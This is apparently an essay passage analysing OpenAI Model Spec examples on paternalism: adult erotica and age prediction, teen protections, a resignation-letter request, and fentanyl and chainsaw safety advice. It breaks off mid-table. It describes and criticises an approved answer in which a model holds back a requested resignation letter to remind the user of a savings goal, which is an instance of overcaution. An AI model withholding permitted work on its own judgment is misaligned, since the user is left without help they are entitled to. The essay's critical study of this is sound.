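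The idea was already in the May 2024 text, in which OpenAI grouped erotica with extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity as content unsuited to a workplace and wrote that it was considering whether it could responsibly permit such material for adults. Brown (2024) called the company's statements confusing in *OpenAI Is Open To AI-Generated Erotica…but Not 'Porn'*, an article for the libertarian magazine *Reason*. OpenAI kept the distinction between erotica and porn, and according to TechSpot, Altman stressed that the planned mode would not turn ChatGPT into a porn generator. The distinction may matter a great deal to OpenAI's reputation, but it matters less to an argument from autonomy, because an adult's freedom to choose what to read does not depend on how tasteful the material is.

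In August 2025, OpenAI also published a survey of over 1,000 people in many countries, who judged how models should answer various requests. OpenAI compared their views with the Spec and reported broad agreement. Some participants wanted models to write erotica for consenting adults, and OpenAI replied that this matched its own intentions but needed more work before release. The survey is evidence of some support for the idea outside the company, but it provides little evidence about whether erotica benefits adults, because participants were judging a model's answers and not reporting on their own lives.

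### From promise to indefinite hold

OpenAI did not release the feature in December 2025. That month, Altman declared a "code red" in a staff memo and told teams to focus on ChatGPT's core experience through the first quarter of 2026, according to TechCrunch and The Hans India's *OpenAI Pushes Back 'Adult Mode' Rollout*. OpenAI now aimed to release the feature, which people had begun to call "adult mode," in that same quarter.

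OpenAI postponed the release again in early March. Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026) reported the delay on March 9, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* reprinted a company spokesperson's statement to Axios. The spokesperson said OpenAI was focusing first on work that was "a higher priority for more users right now", such as gains in intelligence and personalization. OpenAI still believed in treating adults like adults, the spokesperson said, "but getting the experience right will take more time".

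Later that month the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved the project indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) says the decision came after five months, two delays, and objections from employees, advisers and investors. It was one of three reversals within a week, along with the closure of the video app Sora and the collapse of a planned $1 billion investment from Disney. OpenAI confirmed the hold to reporters and, according to TechSpot, said it wanted to refocus on other products, the same reason it had given for closing Sora.

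Both explanations could be true, since a company with limited staff will be quicker to drop a project that its own investors dislike. But they have different implications for the principle. If OpenAI was only short of time, it may release the feature to adults when it has more. If its advisers persuaded it that the feature was unsafe, it will need better safeguards or a different view of the risks before releasing it.

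In September 2026, the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) that OpenAI had set no launch date and that the existing restrictions still applied to requests for erotic content. The new Spec came out on October 29. Mowshowitz found it "philosophically and practically similar" to its predecessor, which makes a quiet reversal of the erotica rule unlikely. There was no sign of a launch by early December, so an adult who asks ChatGPT for the train story will probably still get the non-graphic version.

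### Telling adults from minors

Adult mode depended on OpenAI knowing which users were adults. ChatGPT is meant for people aged 13 and over, and OpenAI cannot see who is typing. In his September essay, Altman said the company was building a system to estimate age from how people use ChatGPT. The Hans India reports that OpenAI introduced age prediction globally in January 2026. The signals include the account's age, the hours when its owner is usually active, and the owner's stated age.

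When the system cannot determine whether a user is an adult, the account gets the version for under-18s. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) repeated this rule and extended it to cases where the company has incomplete information about a user. OpenAI also promised adults a way to verify their age, which they do with a selfie or an identity document. Altman had promised erotica only to *verified* adults, which suggests that an age estimate alone would not have unlocked it. An estimate seems to be enough for milder content such as flirtation.

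Neither Altman's essay nor the December announcement gives an error rate, but a hypothetical example shows why errors are hard to avoid. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and the system recognizes 90 of them while mistaking 5 percent of adults for minors. Ten minors then get the adult version, and 45 of the 135 users on the teen version, a third, are adults. If OpenAI made the system cautious enough to miss only two minors, it might mistake 20 percent of adults for minors. The teen version would then have 98 minors and 180 adults. Because adults greatly outnumber minors, even a small error rate among adults affects many people.

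OpenAI has reason to prefer mistaking adults for minors over mistaking minors for adults. An adult who notices that ChatGPT won't flirt can correct the mistake by verifying their age. A fourteen-year-old who gets the adult version has little reason to report it, and it may go unnoticed by anyone else.

Correcting the mistake can mean showing identification, which Altman acknowledged is a "privacy compromise for adults" but considered a worthwhile tradeoff. In the same essay, he argued that conversations with AI deserve the kind of legal protection given to conversations with a doctor or lawyer. Sexual fantasies are among the most private things anyone could type into a chatbot, and adult mode would have required people to prove who they were, or at least how old they were, before typing them. A gay man in a country that punishes homosexuality might reasonably decide that no story is worth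 the risk of a leak. Adults who never want erotica also lose some privacy, though less, because OpenAI has to analyze everyone's behavior to find the minors.

OpenAI imposes these burdens on adults to protect children, so the burdens are not paternalistic. A shop that asks a thirty-year-old for proof of age is likewise protecting minors, not the thirty-year-old. An adult may still object that the burden is out of proportion to the protection, but this is hard to judge without published error rates.

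### The Under-18 Principles

On December 18, 2025, OpenAI added its Under-18 Principles to the Model Spec, for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI makes four commitments in them:

- put teenagers' safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals
- encourage offline relationships and point to trusted sources of help
- treat teenagers like teenagers, without condescending to them or treating them as adults
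- set clear expectations

The rest of the Spec still applies to teenagers, but where safety and freedom conflict, the first commitment gives priority to safety. The model should not flirt with a teenager who asks it to, and it should take extra care with topics such as sexual roleplay, dangerous activities, drugs, body image, and requests to keep unsafe behavior secret. According to *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens*, from the marketing site ContentGrip, the ban on first-person romantic or sexual roleplay covers prompts with a fictional, historical or educational purpose. A sixteen-year-old studying *Romeo and Juliet* could presumably discuss the balcony scene with ChatGPT but could not act it out with ChatGPT as Romeo.

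OpenAI says it based the principles on developmental science and showed them to outside experts, including the American Psychological Association. The association's chief executive, Arthur Evans, encouraged developers to take "a more protective approach for younger users" and wanted trusted adults to supervise and discuss young people's use of AI. OpenAI had already introduced parental controls, which let parents link their accounts to their children's. Altman wrote in September that if a teenager had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and harm was imminent.

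According to Fox News, experts said the real test of the rules would be how they worked in practice. OpenAI launched a separate teen version of ChatGPT on August 18, 2026. Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media and technology for families, then tested it extensively and concluded that it posed an unacceptable risk. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that it failed in five key areas, and Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that its safeguards did not work as OpenAI had promised. The group tested how the product behaves once it treats someone as a teenager. It did not test how well OpenAI recognizes teenagers, which a company that wants to loosen the rules for adults also has to do well.

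### A sharp line for a gradual capacity

Mill excluded the young from his principle of liberty. He wrote that it applied only to "human beings in the maturity of their faculties", and he left it to the law to fix the age. A soft paternalist can defend this on the grounds that children's choices are often less than fully voluntary. Age is then a rough indicator of the capacity for voluntary choice, which varies from person to person and doesn't change much on an eighteenth birthday.

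Age is a rough indicator because different capacities mature at different times. In *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (2019), Grace Icenogle, Laurence Steinberg and colleagues tested more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in eleven countries. The ability to reason and remember reached adult levels at around 16, but psychosocial maturity, which includes self-restraint in exciting or emotional situations, kept developing beyond 18. A sixteen-year-old may therefore be nearly as well equipped as an adult to avoid mistaking erotica for a guide to real sex, but many nineteen-year-olds are not yet ready to manage the risk of being unable to leave an absorbing conversation late at night.

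Assessing each user's maturity would be worse than setting an age limit. The model would have to question people about their competence or infer it from their conversations, and a clever fifteen-year-old could learn the right answers. Some adults would fail, perhaps because they write poorly or have an intellectual disability, and would lose a freedom that other adults keep. An age limit gives a reckless forty-year-old the same freedom as a prudent one, which is much of what people mean by treating someone like an adult.

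Several age bands would fit development better than a single cutoff. British film classifiers, for example, use separate ratings for 12, 15 and 18. OpenAI applies one set of principles to thirteen-year-olds and seventeen-year-olds, although Evans's remark about younger users suggests that the two ages need different treatment. But narrower bands would be harder to enforce. A system that has trouble telling seventeen from nineteen by the way people type would have at least as much trouble telling fourteen from sixteen, and each extra boundary would put more people in the wrong band.

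### Objections to adult mode

The main objection to adult mode concerns minors. Two weeks before Altman's promise, Vaishnavi J, who advises companies on youth safety, argued in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (2025) that OpenAI must show it can protect teenagers before it offers adults more. Someone can strongly believe in adults' autonomy and still make this objection. It would lose most of its force if OpenAI could identify adults reliably and cheaply, but the findings about the teen version give little reason to trust that it can.

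Other critics worry about the adults. Beatrice Nolan's *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (Fortune, 2025) reported the promise when adults were increasingly turning to AI for intimacy and companionship and OpenAI was under scrutiny for its chatbot's effects on users. Unlike an explicit short story, a chatbot that plays a lover can go on indefinitely and adapt to whatever keeps the user interested, so the user might come to depend on it. Altman did not distinguish between the two when he promised "erotica". A hard paternalist might keep adults from both, while a soft paternalist could allow the story but restrict the chatbot, because dependence can weaken a person's control over whether to continue.

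The commercial objection is about OpenAI's motives. 404 Media presented the announcement as a desperate bid for revenue by a company losing large amounts of money. Critics could also point to an earlier answer by Altman. In August 2025 the interviewer Cleo Abram asked him for a decision that was good for the world but bad for winning the AI race, and he replied that OpenAI had not put a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT. Two months later he promised erotica, which is a different product. But his earlier answer assumed that sexual features bring in users and that a company might do well to resist adding them.

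A bad motive does not make the principle wrong, since a bookseller may defend free speech and also profit from it, but it is a reason to be suspicious of how OpenAI applies the principle. A company that earns more when people talk to its chatbot longer will find it easy to respect choices that keep them talking. One test is whether it is as quick to respect adults' freedom when doing so reduces its revenue, for instance by making it easy for them to limit their own use.

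In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, the technology writer Mike Elgan (2026) argues that the teen version shows OpenAI can make ChatGPT less harmful, and that the company chooses to leave adults exposed because the harms are profitable. He lists the teen version's tighter restrictions on self-harm, violence, eating disorders and explicit content, its help with studying, and a rule that it may not suggest it has personal feelings for the user.

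Elgan's argument is weak when a protection limits what an adult may choose. A cinema can keep children out of a violent film without implying that the film is bad for adults, and an adult who has recovered from an eating disorder may want a frank story about one. His argument is stronger for the rule about personal feelings. If a chatbot misleads people by hinting that it is in love with them, an adult's freedom to choose doesn't justify it, because nobody has chosen to be misled, though an adult who asks for a love story knows it is fiction. OpenAI could meet part of the remaining objection by letting adults turn on the teen protections for themselves, which would give them another option without removing any.

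### The "moral police" reply

In line with the tobacco example, Altman's remark about moral police addresses the moralistic view that ChatGPT should refuse erotica because it is indecent. It does not address concerns about minors or dependence, which are about harm and can be held by people who are indifferent to indecency. Altman addressed those concerns separately, with the promises about teenagers and people in crisis.

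The word "elected" matters because nobody chose OpenAI to set sexual standards for hundreds of millions of people, and standards differ greatly between countries and households. But an adult can still read a novel or use a competitor if ChatGPT refuses, so a refusal is hardly policing. It would be closer to policing if most people did their reading and writing through one company's models.

The comparison with R-rated films is partly helpful because the American film industry, not the government, issues the ratings, which makes them a precedent for a private company setting an age limit without condemning the content. But reviewers can watch a whole film before rating it, and no one can review a conversation before it happens. A cinema clerk can also check a driver's license and hand it back, while ChatGPT has to link the proof of age to an account that may contain years of private messages.

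### A right, a benefit or a product decision

The principle does not give adults a claim on OpenAI to build a particular product, although Altman presents it as a matter of freedom and his lines about paternalism and moral police sound like claims about a right to choose. OpenAI postponed erotica because better personalization was a higher priority for more users, and people do not normally lose a right because a larger group would prefer something else.

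The principle might instead be about what is good for adults. Altman complained that the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable, which is a claim about benefits that a hedonist or a preference theorist could accept. But he never argued that erotica improves people's lives, and the principle would be much weaker if it depended on that argument, because OpenAI would then have to withdraw the freedom whenever research found that the adults who used it were slightly worse off.

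OpenAI promised adult mode, postponed it when it wanted its staff on other work, and shelved it amid objections from investors, advisers and employees. The system-level rule had left the decision to OpenAI throughout. One of the Spec's stated aims is to protect the company's license to operate, which a scandal about children and AI pornography would directly threaten. This explains why adult mode stalled, but not why OpenAI kept affirming the principle after it had stopped work on the feature.

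A narrower reading of the principle makes sense of both. OpenAI may decline to offer adults something for many reasons, including cost, reputation, the law and child safety, but not merely because it disapproves or thinks a competent adult would be better off without it. Read this way, the principle limits OpenAI's reasons for refusing but does not guarantee any product. The reported facts do not show that shelving adult mode broke the principle, though OpenAI would have come close to breaking it if its advisers' objection was that erotica is bad for the adults who want it.

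The approved answer to the train story request is consistent with this reading. The assistant says that it can't write explicit content, writes as much of the story as it is allowed to, and doesn't comment on whether an adult should want the explicit parts.

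## A resignation letter: present requests against long-term goals

In one example in the October 2025 Model Spec, a user asks for a resignation letter, and OpenAI counts simply writing it as a violation because the user had earlier mentioned a goal that quitting might set back. But the letter contains nothing that OpenAI restricts, and adults are generally free to quit their jobs, so by the logic of the tobacco and erotica examples, the model should write it without offering an opinion.

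### The example and the rule

The user plans to quit the next day and asks for a resignation letter that is professional but makes clear they are tired of being passed over for promotions. They have previously told the model that saving for a new home and having a stable income are top priorities. In the approved answer, the model brings up these goals and holds off on drafting the letter. It warns that quitting with no other income lined up could significantly delay the down payment, then lists some things the user could do first. The rejected answer is a perfectly good letter, but OpenAI faults it for ignoring the user's "larger ambitions".

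The example illustrates a rule called "Highlight possible misalignments", which also covers a question about fentanyl use. Misalignment here means a mismatch between where a conversation is heading and what the user wants in the long run, not the usual AI safety sense of a model pursuing the wrong goals. In most situations the model should just do the task. If the conversation may conflict with the user's broader goals, the model should say so briefly and respectfully. Once the user understands the concern, the model should respect their decision. OpenAI says the aim is never to persuade the user, and that the model must not become "annoying, persistent, or argumentative".

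Another example shows how quickly the model should give way. A user says the Earth is flat, and the model replies that scientists agree it is roughly a sphere and asks why they bring it up. If the user mentions that the horizon looks flat, the model explains why, and adds that departing ships disappear hull first. If the user just repeats the claim, the model says that the scientific consensus is otherwise but that it isn't there to persuade them. (An update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false premises, according to OpenAI's release notes, so the current wording may differ.)

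OpenAI compares the model to a conscientious employee, who may politely object when a request seems to go against the user's interests. But the model may not act on its own initiative. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, it can suggest ways to approach the colleague but must never message that person unasked. By the same reasoning, it may mention the down payment but may not write to the user's manager about a promotion.

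### A weak rule that holds back a letter

The rule is a guideline, the lowest of the five authority levels. A user who replies "I know about the house, just write it" overrides it. A user who explains at the start that they have been thinking about resigning for months in effect overrides it too. A developer can switch the rule off for all their users, as a company that sells a letter-writing tool probably would.

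The rule that can delay the letter is only a guideline, and users' instructions outrank guidelines. A later instruction also replaces an earlier one at the same level, but the user's savings goal was never an instruction. It is evidence of what the user wants, and a root rule tells models to read requests in light of the user's background and history. Adding a comment doesn't disobey the request, since the user didn't ask for a letter without one, but holding back the letter is harder to defend.

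OpenAI also says the model's comments should move the task forward, but the approved answer postpones it. A model could follow the rule better by writing the letter and adding two sentences about the down payment above it. Unlike the bystander at Mill's unsafe bridge, the model has time to warn the user, and it can do so in the same message as the letter. Even a soft paternalist therefore has no obvious reason to withhold it.

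One argument for the pause is that an angry person with a finished letter may send it without reading anything else, and a resignation is hard to undo. But the user still has to send the letter, and anyone can write a two-line resignation without help. A pause would be easier to justify if the user had asked the model to email the letter to their boss, because the model itself would then be submitting the resignation.

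### The goals OpenAI assumes

The user in this example stated a goal. When a user hasn't, the 2025 text tells models to assume that the user's long-term goals include learning, self-improvement and truth-seeking. The section on best intentions also has them assume a weak preference for self-actualization, kindness, the pursuit of truth and the general flourishing of humanity, unless evidence suggests otherwise. OpenAI calls these assumptions subtle and says they must never override instructions.

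In practice, a user's long-term goals mostly affect what a model volunteers. If a student asks for help with an algebra problem, a model that assumes she wants to learn will explain the steps and give the answer. If she has forty problems due in the morning and wants only the answers, she can say so.

The goals OpenAI assumes are more high-minded than most people's. A list of what people pursue would presumably include money, comfort, family and fun. OpenAI's list includes neither of the user's goals in the resignation example, a house and a steady income. If the user had never mentioned them, the default goals would have given the model little reason to object to the resignation. Self-improvement might even have counted in favor of leaving a job with no prospect of promotion.

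OpenAI presents the list as an assumption about what users want, not about what is good for them regardless of what they want. One test is whether OpenAI would change the default if a survey found that most users preferred convenience to learning. If so, the list is an estimate of users' preferences. If not, it works more like an objective list of goods, though any user can reject it. The current version may assume less, since Mowshowitz lists kindness among the things OpenAI removed in October 2026.

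### The break-up example

Elsewhere in the 2025 text, a user who is no longer sure they like their boyfriend asks whether to break up with him. In the approved answer, the model says that only the user can decide and suggests thinking back to when things started to change. OpenAI rejects an answer in which the model says yes and tells the user to move on, because this answers the question for the user.

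In both examples, OpenAI is more concerned with the user's decision than with the request, which is why a user who wants a letter gets advice and a user who wants advice gets a question. The employee has announced a decision, and the model checks whether it takes account of a goal that the employee has stated. The person with the boyfriend has not decided and has mentioned no goal that would settle the matter. The model has only a remark from one of the two people involved, which is poor evidence for a confident yes. If the user had said that they wanted children and their boyfriend didn't, the model could presumably point that out, as it points out the down payment to the employee.

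The break-up example belongs to a root section, so users have less room to change this behavior. Someone who asks whether to adopt a dog or go to a breeder can tell the model to just pick one, but someone who describes a relationship at length and asks for a blunt opinion may still be told that only they can decide. Friends often give an opinion when asked, but they tend to know both people and don't advise hundreds of millions of couples, so OpenAI has some reason to be more careful. Still, it is mildly paternalistic to withhold an opinion from an adult who has asked for it so that she will work out the answer herself. OpenAI could avoid this by narrowly interpreting its warning against "making decisions" for users to allow opinions with reasons, since the user can ignore the opinion and still makes the decision herself.

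### Reflection and memory in the current Spec

The October 2026 passage on what users might want after more thought, which is also relevant to the tobacco founder, addresses similar conflicts between present requests and long-term goals. Mowshowitz quotes its example of a user who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. OpenAI adds that people may later see that a choice that seems harder in the moment "better serves their deeper commitments". But the model must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Under this passage, a model may mention the down payment to the employee, but it may not refuse to write the letter because it predicts that the employee will regret sending it.

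In the passage, a model *can* raise these points, whereas in the 2025 example, failing to raise them was a violation. The difference may be small, because Mowshowitz also reports that the model should check with users when it expects they might not endorse a request on reflection. He sums up OpenAI's position as telling people when they are making a foolish choice and then letting them make it.

The new section on context matters more for the resignation example, since the approved answer depends on something the user said in the past. According to KIberblick, OpenAI tells its models not to use or mention context "merely because it is available". They should weigh its usefulness against the risk that it is outdated or misunderstood, or that it would reach the wrong audience. They should also distinguish what a user said from what the model inferred, and not turn a one-off request into a lasting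 preference.

By these standards, the savings goal is reasonably good evidence if the user stated it last month and called it a top priority. It is weaker if the remark is two years old, since the user may have bought the house by now or given up on it, and weaker still if the model inferred the goal from a few questions about mortgages. When something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would have serious consequences, the model should disclose its assumption or ask. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model that automatically pays a user's bills checks with the user first if a payee's bank details have changed.

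The concern about audience applies to the letter itself. In OpenAI's example, a woman once told the model that she was pregnant, and her message to colleagues should not reveal it. Likewise, the resignation letter should not reveal to the employee's boss that the employee has been saving for a house. OpenAI also wants users never to have to wonder whether personalization made an answer worse. The employee might well wonder, because a model with no memory of the savings goal would simply have written the letter.

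### What quitting would cost

OpenAI gives no figures, so suppose the user takes home $4,500 a month, spends $3,300 and saves $1,200. She has $30,000 toward a $48,000 down payment. If she keeps her job, she will have the rest in 15 months.

If she quits tomorrow and is out of work for three months, she will spend $9,900 of her savings and have $20,100 left. At her old salary, she will then need a little over 23 months to save the remaining $27,900, so she can buy the house in about 26 months, eleven months later than planned. Each month without pay puts her $4,500 behind her plan, which takes nearly four months of saving to make up.

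A better-paid job changes the result considerably. The table assumes that any new job pays $500 more a month unless otherwise noted, that she saves the whole raise, and that her spending stays the same.

| What she does | Months until she has the down payment |
|---|---|
| Stays in her job | 15 |
| Quits, finds a job at her old salary after three months | 26 |
| Quits, finds a better-paid job after three months | 19 |
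| Stays three months while she looks, then moves to a better-paid job | 11 to 12 |
| Quits for a better-paid job that starts in two weeks | 12 |

In the last case, quitting tomorrow helps her buy the house sooner. The user in OpenAI's example never said whether she had another job, and many people who say they are quitting tomorrow already have an offer. The approved warning is correct as worded, because it refers to quitting *without* another source of income. But the model could have asked one short question to find out whether the warning applied.

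### Three ways to judge the resignation

On the simplest actual-preference theory, whatever she now wants most is best for her. She wants to leave, so the letter is good for her, and the eleven months matter only if she cares about them. But she still wants the house, and a theorist who counts all her current desires has to weigh that desire against her desire to leave. Appealing to Parfit's global preferences does not settle the conflict, because the wish to own a home concerns a large part of her life, but so might a wish to be someone who doesn't put up with unfair treatment.

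Informed-preference theorists ask what she would choose if she understood the consequences. Suppose she would accept a delay of up to six months in her long-term goal in order to leave now. At her old salary, about seven weeks without pay would cause that delay, so the right choice depends on how quickly she can find work. She may also be counting on unemployment benefits, which people in most American states cannot collect if they quit without what the law regards as good cause. Learning this could change her mind. If she already knows all of this and still wants to leave, her informed preference is the same as her actual one.

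Few objective-list theorists would list home ownership as good in itself, though it may help to provide security or a place for family life. They are more likely to list self-respect, health, and the use of one's abilities, and being repeatedly passed over at work may be bad for all three. Such a theorist could advise her to leave even if that delayed buying a house by eleven months, or to stay if leaving would mean losing close friends or work she does well. Neither recommendation would depend on what she had told the chatbot about saving.

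### Second-order and informed desires

One could treat the savings goal as what she really wants and the resignation as a passing impulse. Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) offers one way to make sense of this view by distinguishing ordinary desires from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. People sometimes want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act, and Frankfurt considered this capacity essential to being a person.

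On this account, the wish for a house is still a first-order desire, even though it is long-term. If she had told the model that she had a habit of quitting in anger and no longer wanted to act on it, she would have a second-order desire that bears directly on her request. By reminding her of it, the model would be helping her with something she had already resolved. Nothing in OpenAI's example suggests that she has such a desire. Frankfurt's critics also doubt that second-order desires deserve special authority. Gary Watson pointed out in 1975 that they are simply more desires. For example, she might have picked up the wish to stay calm from a boss who found her anger inconvenient.

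Theorists of informed desire rely on knowledge instead. In *Well-Being* (1986), James Griffin argued that what matters is fulfilling the desires a person would have if she appreciated the true nature of their objects. If an employee wants to resign because she imagines that her boss will beg her to stay, her desire depends on a mistake. She may have no mistake to correct if she wants to resign because she knows she will never get promoted there.

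Railton's fully informed adviser, described earlier, asks what to want for the person as she actually is. If she is likely to storm out within a month whatever anyone says, the adviser might recommend sending a polite resignation letter now rather than planning to stay three months while she looks for another job. The longer plan would probably turn out better, but only for someone who would stick to it.

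Full information is also hard to define. J. David Velleman argued in 1988 that the same facts can move a person differently depending on how she represents them. A model could tell her that three months without pay would put her eleven months, or $13,500, behind. It could also describe the house she will have to wait for, or twelve more weeks of meetings with the manager who passed her over. All of these descriptions may be true and relevant, but some would push her toward staying and others toward leaving. The theory does not identify one neutral presentation that would reveal her informed desire.

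### Nudges

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008) applied similar ideas to public policy and business. A nudge influences people's choices without forbidding any option or significantly changing financial incentives. The standard example is a pension plan that enrolls workers unless they opt out. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found in 2001 that 86 percent of workers hired under automatic enrollment at one large American company participated, compared with about half of similar workers who had to sign up.

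Thaler and Sunstein called their approach libertarian paternalism. It is libertarian because people can easily opt out, and paternalistic because it aims to make them better off "as judged by themselves". A reminder about the down payment is a nudge of this kind. Withholding the letter until she replies adds a little friction and makes staying in the job the default for at least one more message.

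They argue that some influence on choice is unavoidable, since a cafeteria must put either the fruit or the cake first. A model likewise has to put something first in its answer. But it does not have to bring up a goal from an earlier conversation, so OpenAI needs another justification for the savings reminder. The obvious one is that she would want the reminder, which brings back the question of what she really wants.

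### The critique of purified preferences

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden challenged this way of thinking in "Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" (2016). They argued that many behavioral economists implicitly picture a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, but the shell distorts them through inattention, weak will and other errors. These economists try to purify the person's observed choices by removing the distortions, and treat what remains as the person's true preferences.

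The three economists objected that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists. They imagined someone with full attention, complete information, unlimited powers of reasoning and perfect self-control, who still chose cake or fruit depending on which was at the front of the cafeteria counter. This person has made no error in reasoning. The preference depends on the situation, and there is no underlying one that stays the same across situations, so an adviser who claims to have found one has made it up.

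In the resignation case, the criticism is that the approved answer treats what the user wanted when she was calm and saving money as her real preference, and her anger as a distortion. But her circumstances also influenced what she wanted when she was calm. She may have just visited a house she loved, or not yet heard who got the promotion. Her anger may also be a response to how her employer actually treats her, and setting it aside would then discard information.

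Sunstein discussed a related difficulty in 2018 when he examined the phrase "as judged by themselves". He distinguished people who already have clear preferences, such as a driver who uses GPS to reach a chosen destination, from people with a self-control problem they recognize. He conceded that other people's preferences depend on the nudge and that they would be content afterwards with either outcome, so the phrase does not identify one right answer for them. The employee could belong to any of these groups, and one message plus a remark about a house is not enough to tell which.

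### Does it help to ask once and then defer?

The rule in the 2025 text avoids the worst of this problem. The model mentions the down payment, a goal the user stated herself, and then does as she says, so she decides how much that goal matters today. It doesn't have to act on its own theory of what she really wants, as it would if it refused to write the letter or quietly wrote a weak one.

However, the model still chooses what to mention. She may also have told it that her doctor is worried about her stress, or that she promised herself last year to leave by summer. A model that mentions only the house steers her toward staying, even if it then defers to her completely. OpenAI's rule against selective emphasis should apply here, so a fair reminder would include her earlier remarks in favor of both leaving and staying.

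Her reply also doesn't show what she wanted all along. She might decide to stay after reading about the down payment and decide to leave after reading about the stress. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden could say that asking once has only produced another preference in another context. This is a serious problem for anyone who defends the pause as a way to discover her true good. It is less serious if the pause is meant to give her relevant information before she makes her own decision, because that defense doesn't require her answer to reveal her true good.

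In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden instead judges arrangements by the opportunities they give people to get what they want, whether or not their wants are consistent. By that standard, a letter with a short note is better than a note alone. She can send, save or delete the letter, and she knows about the down payment whichever she chooses.

A model that asks about the house only once per conversation may still nag the user, who could return for help with a cover letter, then with a budget, and hear about the house each time. To avoid this, the model would have to remember that she has already answered. But if she said on Tuesday that leaving mattered more to her than the house, OpenAI, in its guidance on context, warns against treating that as a permanent preference too.

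## An adult who uses fentanyl: risks to one's own health

The guideline behind the resignation example also covers a user whose life may be at risk. In the October 2025 Model Spec, someone asks whether it is bad that they use fentanyl twice a week. Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that doctors prescribe for severe pain, and it is up to fifty times as strong as heroin. The user mentions no long-term goal that the drug threatens, but a model can safely assume that nearly everyone who asks such a question wants to stay alive.

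### Two warnings about fentanyl

In the approved answer, the model explains that fentanyl is potent and addictive, that even small amounts can be dangerous, and that it is often mixed with other substances, which makes its effects unpredictable. The model suggests that someone using it without a prescription talk to a healthcare provider or a support group. In the rejected answer, the model apologizes, says that it "cannot in good conscience endorse or encourage" fentanyl use, and calls regular use incredibly risky.

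Both answers warn of overdose and addiction, and the rejected one does so more forcefully, so the warning itself can't be the problem. OpenAI doesn't explain its verdict, but the obvious fault is the opening sentence. There the model withholds endorsement and encouragement that the user never asked for, as if the user had wanted permission. The approved answer is also more useful because it mentions the unreliable supply and suggests where to find help, but the rejected answer would still sound like a reprimand if it included that information.

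The user did ask what the model thinks, and "bad" can mean either morally wrong or harmful. The approved answer treats it as a health question, in line with OpenAI's rules against preaching. This reading also has a practical benefit, because people who feel judged may not ask a later question, such as what to do when a friend stops breathing.

The approved answer also allows for lawful use by limiting its advice to "non-prescription forms". Patients with chronic pain often wear fentanyl patches, which they usually replace every 72 hours, or slightly more than twice a week. A patient who described her patches this way would read in the rejected answer that her medicine is "incredibly risky and harmful".

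Neither answer is a clear case of paternalism, because the user remains as free to take the drug as before. Mill thought the law could require warning labels on poisons without violating anyone's liberty, since "the buyer cannot wish not to know" that the product is poisonous. A user who already knows the risks may still get tired of hearing about them. Because the rule is only a guideline, someone who writes "I know the risks, I just want to know why it makes me itch" should get an answer about itching.

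### Chainsaws, kitchen knives and imminent danger

OpenAI has a stricter rule for immediate physical danger. Under the root section "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm", the model should act on its own initiative when it notices a dangerous situation, and should avoid advice that could immediately injure someone if wrong. It must do this without judging the user or being "prescriptive about the solution".

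In one example, a user on a video call points to a chainsaw and asks how to use it. The approved answer assumes the user is a beginner and recommends professional guidance. The rejected answer is "Just pick it up and start cutting!" In another example, a user chopping vegetables with a loose grip asks whether their technique is right. The model should point out the grip and recommend a video on knife handling. OpenAI rejects an answer that only says the user will get hurt, because it offers no direction. It also rejects one that only recommends professional guidance, because that is unhelpful.

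OpenAI rejects a recommendation for the knife that is almost word for word the one it approves for the chainsaw. It tells the model to consider how serious the risk is and how much skill the user needs to manage it, and the two tools differ greatly in both. A bad grip on a kitchen knife usually leads to a cut finger, and one sentence can correct the grip. A chainsaw can kill a beginner in a second, and no short answer replaces training. Still, the approved chainsaw answer is thin and could have mentioned protective clothing and kickback, the sudden upward jerk of the saw that causes many of the worst injuries.

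Users cannot switch off a root rule, but what they say about themselves can change what it requires of the model. If a forester says she has felled trees for twenty years and asks about chain tension, the model can answer in detail because she is unlikely to hurt herself through ignorance. In doing so, it still follows the rule, because OpenAI tells it to consider the user's skill.

During a video call, the model should warn a user about unstable scaffolding overhead without being asked. If someone leaves a pan unattended on a lit stove, the model should say nothing until black smoke appears. OpenAI counts an earlier warning as a violation, which keeps the model from supervising users whenever they cook.

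The ban on being prescriptive works badly in an emergency. When a user reports a strong smell of gas in the kitchen, the approved answer is that they "might consider leaving the area immediately". A gas company would tell them to get out. A direct instruction would not override any choice the user has made, because they asked what they should do first and obviously want to survive. OpenAI approves a firmer answer when a stranger is hanging around outside a user's home. In that case, the model lists steps to take immediately, starting with a call to emergency services.

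### Medical, legal and financial advice

A third rule covers medical, legal and financial advice, which people usually get from licensed professionals. The model should give users information but no definitive advice, and add a short disclaimer or suggest qualified help. If a user gets dizzy on standing up, the model can explain that a drop in blood pressure often causes this, list common reasons such as dehydration, and say when to see a doctor. It should not tell the user they have orthostatic hypotension, the medical name for that drop. If a user asks whether to buy a company's stock, the model should give the arguments on both sides but no verdict, and simply declining to answer is a violation.

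This rule has developer-level authority, so a developer, such as a company that builds a tool for hospital pharmacists, can remove it, but a user cannot, even by promising not to sue. The table shows the authority, as of October 2025, of each rule that may apply to a question about drugs or dangerous tools.

| Rule | Level | Can a user switch it off? |
|---|---|---|
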